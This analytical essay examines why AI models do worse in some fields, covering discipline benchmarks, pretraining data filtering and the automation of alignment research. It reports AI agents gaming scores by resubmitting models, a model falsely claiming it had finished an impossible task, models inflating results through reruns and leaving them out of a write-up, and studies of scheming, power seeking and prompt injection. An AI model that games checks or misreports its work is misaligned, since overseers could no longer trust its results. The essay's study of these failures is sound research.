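| Engineering | 55.4 | 53.9 | 59.2 | 56.4 |
| Military science | 3.4 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 46.3 |
| Management | 3.8 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 51.5 |
| Education | 0.4 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 46.3 |
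| History | 1.0 | 48.3 | 61.0 | 36.8 |
| Agronomy | 1.4 | 47.0 | 50.9 | 41.0 |
| Literature and arts | 0.6 | 46.9 | 55.8 | 39.4 |

These models are almost two years old. Current models would score much higher, and the order of the disciplines may have changed. The table is useful mainly because so many models answered the same questions in so many fields.

The raw ranking needs a correction, because the questions are much harder in some disciplines than in others. Du and colleagues rate 42.8% of the science questions as hard, but only 1.4% of those in agronomy and 0.4% of those in history. Over the whole benchmark, o1 answered 64.4% of the easy questions, 61.4% of the middling ones and 53.7% of the hard ones. Applying those three rates to each discipline's mix gives the score o1 would have had if difficulty were all that mattered. For agronomy this is

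0.534 × 64.4 + 0.452 × 61.4 + 0.014 × 53.7 ≈ 62.9

and the true score was 12 points lower. Education was 10 points below its expected score, literature and arts 8, management 6, and history and military science between 2 and 3. Science was 3 points above and law 2 above, while economics, engineering, medicine, philosophy and sociology all came within a point.

This is only a rough correction. The difficulty ratings depend partly on how often models got the questions right, so using them to adjust models' scores is slightly circular. Removing questions that models usually answered correctly must also have narrowed the differences between disciplines. The team started with a similar number of reference books for every subfield, but ended up with 9,838 questions in science and 485 in agronomy, because far more of the science questions were difficult enough to keep.

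### Revenue, text or checkability

Revenue explains part of this pattern. Law, medicine, economics and engineering all have customers and did about as well as expected or better, while agronomy, at the bottom, belongs to a sector too small to be included in GDPval. But sociology and philosophy did as well as medicine, and neither has much of a market. The sociology score could easily be 8 points off, because it is based on only 143 questions. Management scored poorly, but its label is misleading. Only 142 of its 501 questions are about business administration, a lucrative field, and 150 are about libraries, information and archives.

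Checkability explains the scores no better, if the share of questions that need calculation is a fair measure of it. The rank correlation between that share and the average score is about 0.2, or about 0.3 with o1's corrected scores. With only thirteen disciplines, either correlation could be due to chance. SuperGPQA is also a poor test of this explanation, because every question on it has one agreed answer. A lawyer's work includes drafting and advice that no program can mark, and a model could answer every textbook law question correctly and still do that work badly.

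Du and colleagues suggest that the best models perform similarly in technical fields partly because of "concentrated optimization efforts by model developers". Their figures support this only weakly. Relative to the average score, the ten best models' scores varied less in management and in military science, which hardly any developer can have been optimising for, than in engineering. They varied as much in science as in law.

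The total amount of text about a field does not predict performance well either. People have written an enormous amount about literature, art and history, but models did relatively badly on all three. Many questions in these fields, as in agronomy, probably depend on a particular fact that few pages mention, such as the date of an excavation or the diet of a farmed fish. The knapsack argument implies that a model short of capacity will not learn such facts, however large the field is.

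The comparison between o1 and o3-mini fits this account. The smaller o3-mini matched o1 in science and came within three points in engineering, but it was 18 points behind in law and sociology and 24 behind in history. Du and colleagues wonder whether leaked test questions explain the small models' good results in science and engineering. A simpler explanation is that a small model can reason well but has less room for facts. If so, this limit affected law despite its commercial value. OpenAI had every reason to want a cheap model that knew the law, but o3-mini still fell nearly as far behind o1 there as in any other discipline.

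DeepSeek's models show that training on checkable problems can improve scores in other fields too. The company made R1-Zero from its pretrained model V3-Base by RL alone, without demonstrations, largely on problems whose answers a program can verify. R1-Zero scored 21 to 31 points higher than V3-Base in each of the 13 disciplines, including 30 in science, 28 in history and 25 in agronomy. Some of the gain comes from the test conditions, since R1-Zero could write up to 32,000 tokens before answering and V3-Base only 4,000. RL cannot have taught R1-Zero the history it needed. It probably learned to use the partial knowledge it already had to eliminate wrong options. Agronomy gained almost as much as science, but it started lower and remained the weakest discipline.

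The choice of pretraining text probably also affects the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Doubao 1.5 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, by about 11 points in history and 8 in literature and arts, but lost to it by about 10 in both science and medicine. Du and colleagues suspect that Chinese companies' models have an advantage because many of the questions come from Chinese textbooks. ByteDance researchers also helped build the benchmark. If the textbooks are the reason, a field's score depends partly on whether the developer trained on the textbooks used to write the questions, a factor unrelated to revenue, difficulty or checkability.

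### Medicine, drug discovery and agronomy

Medicine and agronomy make a better comparison than most pairs in the table because both are applied biology, both depend on many facts, and few questions in either need calculation. Medicine has far more paying customers, but it also has more text, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of customers from the effect of text.

Every reasoning model that Du and colleagues tested did better in medicine, by between 5 and 12 points, even though the medical questions were harder. The scores before post-training are more revealing, because a shortage of text should already show at that stage, while expert demonstrations and scored tasks arrive later:

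| Model | Medicine before (%) | Agronomy before (%) | Medicine after (%) | Agronomy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.5 | 29.3 | 49.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38.8 | 38.8 | 42.2 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.7 | 28.7 | 46.1 | 41.2 |

For Llama and Qwen, scores in the two subjects were level after pretraining and about six points apart after post-training. Qwen's agronomy score fell slightly. This is what one would expect if developers bought medical exercises and no agricultural ones. DeepSeek's model doesn't fit this explanation, because its gap was already present after pretraining and then narrowed slightly. With only 485 agronomy questions, each gap has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the table is suggestive at best.

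Drug discovery is commercially valuable, but its results are expensive to check. A pharmaceutical company would pay a great deal for a model that could pick the right molecule, but testing its choice takes laboratory work and then years of clinical trials. SuperGPQA's 278 pharmacy questions cannot measure that ability because they cover textbook knowledge. A developer could pay for partial checks, such as experiments on whether a molecule binds to its target, and reward a model for predicting the results. Someone breeding a drought-resistant crop faces a similar delay but has a smaller budget for the experiments that would shorten it. Revenue may therefore matter most in fields where checking is expensive but possible, because whether anyone pays for the check depends on it. Mathematics did not need that money because volunteers had already built much of Mathlib.

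### An experiment that removed one subject

Comparisons between disciplines always leave several possible explanations for a difference in competence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of data on competence by changing only one subject in the pretraining data. They wanted to know whether a model would be safer if it had never been trained on text about biological weapons. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot stop others from modifying the model, so refusals added in post-training are easy to remove.

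The researchers filtered the pretraining text by using a list of technical terms to flag potentially problematic documents, which a trained classifier then judged. To compare the effects, they pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models on "proxy knowledge", meaning biology that someone would need on the way to making a weapon, rather than on real weapons knowledge. They kept the filtered dataset private.

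The filtered models were much worse at this part of biology, but the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities. None of the usual alternative explanations can account for the loss. The text existed, since the unfiltered models were trained on it, and the tests and the difficulty of the subject were the same for both sets of models.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards could withstand. That is good for safety but discouraging for a neglected discipline, whose entire literature may be smaller than 300 million tokens. If a developer leaves a small field out of pretraining, adding a modest collection of papers later may not make up for it.

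Commercial neglect would rarely exclude a subject as thoroughly as this experiment did. A developer with no interest in forestry does not remove every page that mentions trees, and a model learns some of a neglected subject from other text. The experiment is therefore better read as showing the most harm that leaving out a subject can do. The models were also small by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues want to see how filtering works on larger ones. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant pages that a filter misses.

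The absence of side effects also matters for the commercial explanation, because a company could drop an unprofitable subject from its training data, use the tokens for something else, and see no change on any benchmark outside that subject.

### Small fields that matter for safety

Some fields, such as pandemic preparedness, toxicology and the monitoring of nuclear agreements, matter far more to public safety than their revenue suggests, because the people they protect are not the ones who would buy the software. Their main customers are governments and public institutions, they have few specialists, and success is hard to grade because it often means that nothing happened. Alignment research also belongs in this group.

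Models are probably weak in these fields for different reasons. In nuclear monitoring, much of the relevant material is secret, so data would remain scarce however much a developer spent. Toxicology has public data and laboratory tests, and a developer could presumably build tasks from them if it wanted to. In biosecurity, the cause may be deliberate safety measures rather than commercial neglect. The knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous pathogen overlaps with the knowledge needed to make one, and a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* removes both. Leading models also refused some biology tasks in the GDPx tests, and such refusals similarly make models less useful to people defending against biological threats.

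General benchmarks are unlikely to show which of these fields models are weak in. SuperGPQA covers more small fields than most, but its minimum is only 50 questions per subfield. With 50 questions, a score near the middle of the range has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the results might well not show that a model is 10 points worse at epidemiology than at surgery. Public health and preventive medicine together have 292 questions, split among epidemiology, toxicology, nutrition, and maternal and child health.

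### Looking papers up instead of learning them

A model that has not learned a field can still draw on documents about it through retrieval, in which a search tool finds relevant documents and places them in the model's context window with the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the removed knowledge when it was supplied this way. This was a weakness for their purposes, since an attacker with a search tool could get around the filter. In a small field of biology, it means a model with poor recall may still do useful work if it has learned enough general biology to follow the papers.

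Retrieval works best when the literature is small. If a paper takes up about 15,000 tokens, a context window of a million tokens holds about 65 papers. A user could include everything written on lasagna modules and still have room for much of the background. A field with 3,000 papers would need 45 million tokens, so a search tool must select which papers to include, and it may miss some. If an answer depends on five papers and the tool finds each of them 90% of the time, it will find all five only 59% of the time, and the model may not detect that one is missing.

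Search also depends on the quality of the available sources. While building SuperGPQA, Du and colleagues found that websites offering worked solutions were often wrong, and that several leading models gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning. Some of the team's own experts had also trusted these sites, and correcting the errors took a lot of time and money. A model can compare many sources in a large field, but in a very small one the mistaken page may be the only page, so the model needs enough background to doubt it. Even with free use of the web, the experts who reviewed the questions spent over half an hour on each.

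Telling a model which subfield a question comes from helps it only a little. When Du and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 72B, its score rose from 40.8% to 41.9%, and the smallest models gained nothing. A label only helps a model find knowledge it already has, so a user with a question about forestry has to provide the relevant information about forestry.

Retrieval and pretraining can't supply what specialists don't write down, which usually includes the published results they have failed to reproduce, the measurements they distrust and the approaches their colleagues gave up on years ago. In a profitable field, a developer can hire specialists to turn this knowledge into demonstrations and rubrics, as laboratories now do in law and medicine. A field with a few dozen specialists and no customers has the same kind of unwritten knowledge, but developers have little commercial reason to collect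 it, so a model with a search tool can find only what those specialists chose to publish.

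## Alignment research

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how to check whether they do. The field is small and sells almost nothing directly, but unlike forestry or toxicology, it has some researchers who work at AI companies. How well AI models can do this work matters more than in most fields, because one leading plan for making very capable future systems safe is to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI agents. The plan could fail if agents are much better at making models more capable than at making them safe.

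Some alignment research has measurable results. A researcher may try to make a model deceive its users less often, or stop it from giving in to a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy), and a test can show whether the behaviour became less common. Conceptual research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether good behaviour in experiments is a reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations, or whether an argument that a new system is safe is sound.

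### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate the results:

- **"Number go up" work** has one clear measure, such as a model's loss on web text.
- **"Normal science"** raises vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Researchers can settle many of them with further experiments or with mathematics.
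- **Conceptual research** offers neither kind of help at the time when someone has to judge it. People can only think about it and argue.

Work belongs in the last group if there is no test for it, regardless of the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so it counts as normal science.

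Some alignment research is "number go up" work, which tries to improve a metric, such as by lowering a model's sycophancy score. Some is normal science, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is in training. Some is mostly conceptual, such as working out how a future system might evade control or whether the case for deploying it is sound. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, which has an advantage over biology because its experiments run at the speed of computers. He worries most about the conceptual work, because people have a poor record of agreeing on which philosophy or futurism is right.

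He also names two obstacles unrelated to checking. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI systems are also generally better at tasks where developers have made a special effort, and expected revenue could affect which tasks those are.

### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic published the most direct test of AI agents at alignment research in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten common failures in small open models. The agents worked on one failure at a time:

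1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote up each known method as a recipe.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each one proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI training. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.
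5. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%, so the agents gained nothing by fixing the behaviour on only some of the tests. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

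Chen, Wen and Kirchner report these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed (%) | Size of the larger model used as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96 | 2× |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79 | 2× |
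| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67 | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57 | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41 | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 | 2× |
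| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 | 2× |

For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection, for example, replaced ordinary text with an agent using tools. The gains persisted when the team applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The team also used Petri, an automated audit in which another model generates new scenarios and tests the model in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. Petri is a cleaner test than the held-out benchmarks because the team had used the scores on those benchmarks to decide which of the leading methods to study further.

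The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

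This comparison favours the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw the score each time, while the researchers submitted an idea and got no chance to improve it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. The cost difference is harder to dispute. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 plus GPU time, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour the study paid.

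The agents mostly applied published techniques. In 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy, they had the model write its own non-sycophantic answers and then trained it on those, as an earlier paper had done. Starting an agent from one of the human ideas did not help, perhaps because all the agents had already read the same literature.

As a side effect, the ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but none of the winning methods came from cheating.

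In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic's own alignment training covers far more than these ten failures, so this is not evidence that 2,400 examples could replace it.

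When people have already built good benchmarks for a failure, agents can search for a remedy quickly and cheaply. They need several benchmarks, because methods they tuned on a single one did not improve behaviour elsewhere. The work is largely reading papers, writing code and running training jobs, all of which developers have commercial reasons to train models to do. The agents' ability to do this work is therefore probably a case of useful transfer from a profitable domain to an unprofitable one.

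### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that success on such tasks is weak evidence about the rest of the field. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are troublesome when people make systematic errors in judging them.

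According to this argument, a developer needs a good estimate of the probability that a new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim, before deploying it. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests, judge how much these reveal, and combine many such results into one estimate. Human judgement is unreliable both in interpreting the proxies and in combining the results, so if developers train agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. The developer could end up confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent had tried to sabotage anything.

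People also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Agents produce more research than people can read carefully, and they make unfamiliar kinds of errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents built on the same model also tend to share the same blind spots.

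A hypothetical example shows how much shared blind spots could matter. Suppose a system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and it passes ten safety studies. A system that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the probability that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, in which case every system passes. A scheming system would then pass all ten about 20% of the time, and the probability that this one is scheming would be about 17%. A hundred more studies built on the same assumption would barely change that figure.

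The argument is partly a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite current failures, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had finished an impossible coding task, but accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Agents may also become better than people at spotting shared assumptions. Nobody has a good way to measure that yet, which is part of the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

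### Safe and unsafe feedback

In most sciences, later evidence exposes mistakes. Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment research may lack this protection. Researchers in any field have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may be misleading.

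Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, gets fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. By safe, Griffin means that measuring the research's success is safe, not that the research itself is. It may be hard to tell at first whether a research idea is good, but eventually benchmark scores either improve or don't. Even the results of a task as vague as writing a document on company culture might eventually show up in profit. To get equally direct feedback on the alignment of a superintelligent system, someone would have to deploy it, see whether it caused a catastrophe and then correct it.

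*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues instead that safety research does not differ so drastically from research in other fields. The ten failures partly support this, since researchers can measure sycophancy in a small model directly and safely. Griffin's argument applies mainly to questions about systems too capable for researchers to test safely.

Revenue is also hard to separate from checkability, because profit is both a reason to train a model for a task and a signal of whether the training worked. A developer that sells a coding agent learns from its customers, at no extra cost, whether the agent is useful, but customers are unlikely to notice a mistake in a developer's safety argument.

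### Research that developers badly want to automate

Capabilities research is a useful comparison because leading developers have strong reasons to automate it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic has said that people still make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. If incentives were enough to make models competent, models should be excellent at AI research.

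AI models are excellent at parts of alignment research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model. To test agents on questions without such a measure, the researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

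The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, close to those in the original papers, and tested them on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although both finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

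The agents also had automated reviews of their drafts, which identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They failed despite this feedback, either because responding creatively to criticism is hard in itself or because nobody had trained them to do it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. Agents also do badly at open-ended research outside AI. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on writing follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and none of the 135 results met all the conditions the scientists had set.

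Epoch AI tested a harder kind of task that did have a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique. Their techniques were compared with a recent human method, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much the technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

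Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. The models noted this in their reasoning, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. Two newer models probably had the human method in their training data but still failed to match its full gain, so a lack of ideas was not their only weakness.

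Difficulty explains why agents failed at this task and succeeded against the ten alignment failures better than checkability or computing power does. The alignment agents had to improve on a model with an obvious fault, mostly by adapting published remedies, while Epoch AI's models had to invent a new method that improved on a strong existing one. Checkability alone can't explain the results, since this task had a score too. Nor can computing power, since all 1,601 half-hour attempts in the Anthropic study took about 800 GPU-hours, while each model in Epoch AI's test had 3,000 for a single problem.

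### Incentives or checkability

The comparison most useful for telling the two explanations apart has four parts:

| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers have a strong incentive** | Speeding up the training of a small model: agents beat human experts | Open-ended AI research: the original authors rejected both papers |
| **Little direct revenue** | Reducing alignment failures that have benchmarks: agents beat one-off human ideas | Judging safety arguments: no good measurement exists |

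Agents do well at research tasks that are easy to check, whether or not developers have a strong incentive to automate them. They do badly at open-ended AI research, which developers want to automate more than almost anything else. This suggests that checkability explains much more than incentives about which parts of research today's models can do. Intrinsic difficulty could also explain the pattern, because the work that is hard to check is probably harder for people as well.

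The table has two weaknesses. It has no result for conceptual alignment research, so models could be even worse at that than at open-ended AI research, and low revenue might be a reason. Fixing the alignment failures that have benchmarks also has some commercial value, since a company that sells an assistant wants it to ignore instructions hidden in an e-mail.

Incentives may also affect who builds the tests that make a domain checkable in the first place. OpenAI chose occupations with large total wages for GDPval, so it paid experts to grade office work. Scientists and companies have built benchmarks for sycophancy and jailbreaks, but comparatively few people are building tests of whether a model can find the flaw in a safety argument. Developers' safeguards can also be an obstacle, as when leading models refused some of the alignment tasks in the GDPx tests.

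### What customers pay for

Customers want models that are honest and reliable, so revenue already pays for some alignment work. A law firm loses money if a model invents a precedent, and a software company loses time if an agent cheats to make tests pass. Carlsmith argues that developers also have strong economic reasons to find better ways of evaluating work that is hard to judge, because businesses want AI to design products, plan strategy and find treatments for cancer. Those methods might carry over to alignment research.

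This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is simply a neglected domain, but it applies only to failures that customers notice and will pay to remove. A model that merely appears honest in every situation its customers meet would sell as well as one that is honest. Customers also can't yet complain about failures that appear only in more capable systems, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that these failures often have no benchmark either.

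Fixing the problems customers notice can also fall short of what researchers want. Marks (2025) explains in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that many researchers treat reward hacking and sycophancy as test cases for a general solution. A fix for one that did nothing for the other would be useful to a company but might not be real progress on alignment.

Commercial demand doesn't ensure success even with the failures that customers notice. Sycophancy, concealed uncertainty and hallucination are among the most obvious to ordinary users, but Anthropic's agents closed the least of the gap on these three. The study used different models and benchmarks for each failure, so this ranking is only suggestive.

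Carlsmith thinks developers may concentrate on automating capabilities research and turn to sciences such as biology late, when models are already much more powerful and possibly dangerous. Methods that a pharmaceutical company would have paid for might then arrive too late to help alignment research. Mistakes are also more serious in this field than elsewhere. A company can try again after a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety argument.

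### Recording how researchers work

Alignment researchers could record the false starts and changes of mind that their papers leave out, and save them to train future models. Edit histories of shared documents would take almost no effort to collect. Recordings of meetings and screens would capture more, and researchers could occasionally think aloud while working. Neel Nanda recorded himself solving a small research problem this way and estimated that the narration would add 10–20% to the time.

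The field is so small that the recordings would not amount to much text. If 500 researchers each produced 5,000 words a day for 200 days, the total would be 500 million words, or about 0.7 billion tokens. Even repeated twenty times, that would make up only about 0.1% of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. The recordings would probably be more useful late in training, as demonstrations of how to approach a problem.

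They would also capture bad judgement along with good. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so a developer would have to decide which researchers the model should imitate. It is an open question whether a model can learn a researcher's judgement from the visible traces of the work, without access to the thoughts behind it.

Privacy and security are practical obstacles, since the recordings would contain private conversations and perhaps unpublished ways of making models more capable. Alignment researchers also spend much of their day designing and debugging experiments, and a developer could use recordings of that work equally well to train a model for capabilities research. If access to the data were open, capabilities research might benefit more because it is better funded.

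### Building graded alignment tasks

Research problems with known answers could serve as practice for problems without them. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources. One is work that a specialist can judge easily but an outsider can't. The specialist supplies the right answer, and experimenters measure how much a given method of checking helps the outsider. The other is completed research too recent to be in a model's training data. A developer could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project and compare what it does next with what the original researchers did.

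They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another look for them with the help of AI. When a model points out a gap in a conceptual argument, an expert can usually confirm it, but if the model finds no gap, the expert still doesn't know whether one exists. Planting errors lets the organisers see which of them a reviewer has missed. However, this only covers the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and the most dangerous kinds may be ones nobody has considered.

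Some graded research tasks already exist. Kirgis and colleagues ran projects that the original authors graded. Lee and colleagues found a format that takes less work, in which a scientist writes down the conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet and a model checks them one by one. Alignment researchers could do the same with their own unfinished ideas. The format suits experiments better than arguments, because someone must be able to state in advance what a good result would look like.

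A deeper difficulty is that developers would train agents on these tasks in the hope that the skill carries over to judging a new system's safety. Confirming that it did would require someone who could evaluate those judgements, and the training was proposed because nobody can. Bowkis and colleagues, who raise this difficulty, regard predicting when skills carry over as an unsolved research problem.

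### Should alignment have a score?

Marks would like at least one branch of alignment research to be like fields where everyone knows what progress looks like. For example, people who design model architectures try to lower the loss, and people who work on RL try to raise the reward. Alignment researchers find it hard to say what they are trying to achieve, which makes it difficult to train newcomers or tell which approaches are working.

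His proposal concerns auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model. Researchers would first build a set of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. An AI agent would then try to find each flaw. A new auditing tool would count as progress if it raised the agent's success rate. Because the agent has no memory of earlier attempts, researchers could repeat the same test, which they can't do with human auditors who have already seen the answer.

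Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which nobody can score against the old ones. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a metric to improve, they would have missed most of what followed, because they could not have known which metrics mattered. In his view, the preference in machine learning for higher scores over deep explanations is a large part of why alignment is a problem, and a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He also doesn't want to make the field less confusing for newcomers, because he thinks it really is confusing.

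Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but said he was defending one particular measure rather than asking for measures in general. He thought Ngo should explain what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as physicists did in 1945 with the atomic bomb.

Other researchers raised more practical doubts. Fabien Roger thought that building good model organisms was the hardest and most valuable part, and that a tool would often find a flaw either almost every time or hardly ever, leaving little room for gradual progress. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simple questioning exposes them, and a tool that works on them might fail on one that hides its aims well.

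Model organisms also cost far more than a typical RL task, which costs $200–$2,000. Marks estimated that an early one took 8 to 12 months of staff time and that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months, which would cost $36,000–$72,000 at $150 an hour and 160 hours a month. A hundred would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two hours. The greater obstacle is probably that they would take 12 to 25 years of work by people with rare skills.

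Anthropic's study of the ten failures offers some support to both Marks and Ngo. Once alignment work had a score, agents made rapid progress on it at very little cost, as Marks would hope. But nearly all of their methods for sycophancy were variations on one published idea, which is the sort of work Ngo argues a score encourages. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner required two more agents to submit only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, the scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the new method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy. Agents can evidently be pushed away from familiar methods without lowering their scores, but the benchmark scores did not show which of the unfamiliar methods would also work in the audits.

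## Publicly and charitably funded training data

A government or charity can pay for training data without expecting to sell anything, so publicly funded projects show what changes when the developer has no revenue to maximise. The main example is Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released in September 2025 with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss Confederation funded and supported the work, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025), a statement from the university in Lugano. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner, but anyone can download the models for free, and their technical lead calls them "built for the public good" in EPFL's *Apertus*.

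### How the Apertus team chose its text

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data, or roughly 6 trillion tokens, is not in English. Apertus was therefore trained on nearly five times as many non-English tokens as Llama 3, although the two training runs were about the same length.

Nearly all of Apertus's multilingual text comes from FineWeb2, a web dataset that the company Hugging Face gives away under a permissive licence. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that most earlier multilingual datasets applied one mostly fixed set of filters to every language, which risks discarding good text. For example, a filter that rejected pages whose words average more than ten letters would mostly remove junk in English, but it would remove ordinary prose in a language that builds long compound words. FineWeb2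 covers too many languages for anyone to handle one at a time, so its pipeline sets filters automatically from statistics about each language. One filter looks for very common words, the equivalents of "the" and "of", and Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that the lists of these words came from Wikipedia. The statistics are presumably less reliable for a language whose Wikipedia is tiny.

These filters separate usable text from junk but don't pick out the most informative pages. The Apertus team used trained classifiers to do that in the 20 languages with the most text, keeping the best third of pages at first and the best tenth later. The other languages had too little text for this, so the team didn't filter their pages for quality.

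### The weight of a small language

The team wanted to keep all the languages in their natural proportions, so when it discarded two thirds of the pages in the large languages, it also discarded a random two thirds of the pages in the small ones. Later it kept only a tenth. If each stage of training drew on its datasets in proportion to their size, the small-language text used to train the 70-billion-parameter model was equivalent to one pass through little more than half of such text in FineWeb2.

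That figure is surprisingly low for a project whose aims include better coverage. Four passes over the data, which the experiments on repetition suggest is usually safe, would have given the small languages about seven times the weight they got. Caution is reasonable, because when Foroutan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, gave small languages extra weight, performance in the larger ones got worse. Still, the lack of a sales motive changed which languages Apertus included much more than it changed their relative weights. Natural proportions reflect who writes on the web, which depends partly on income.

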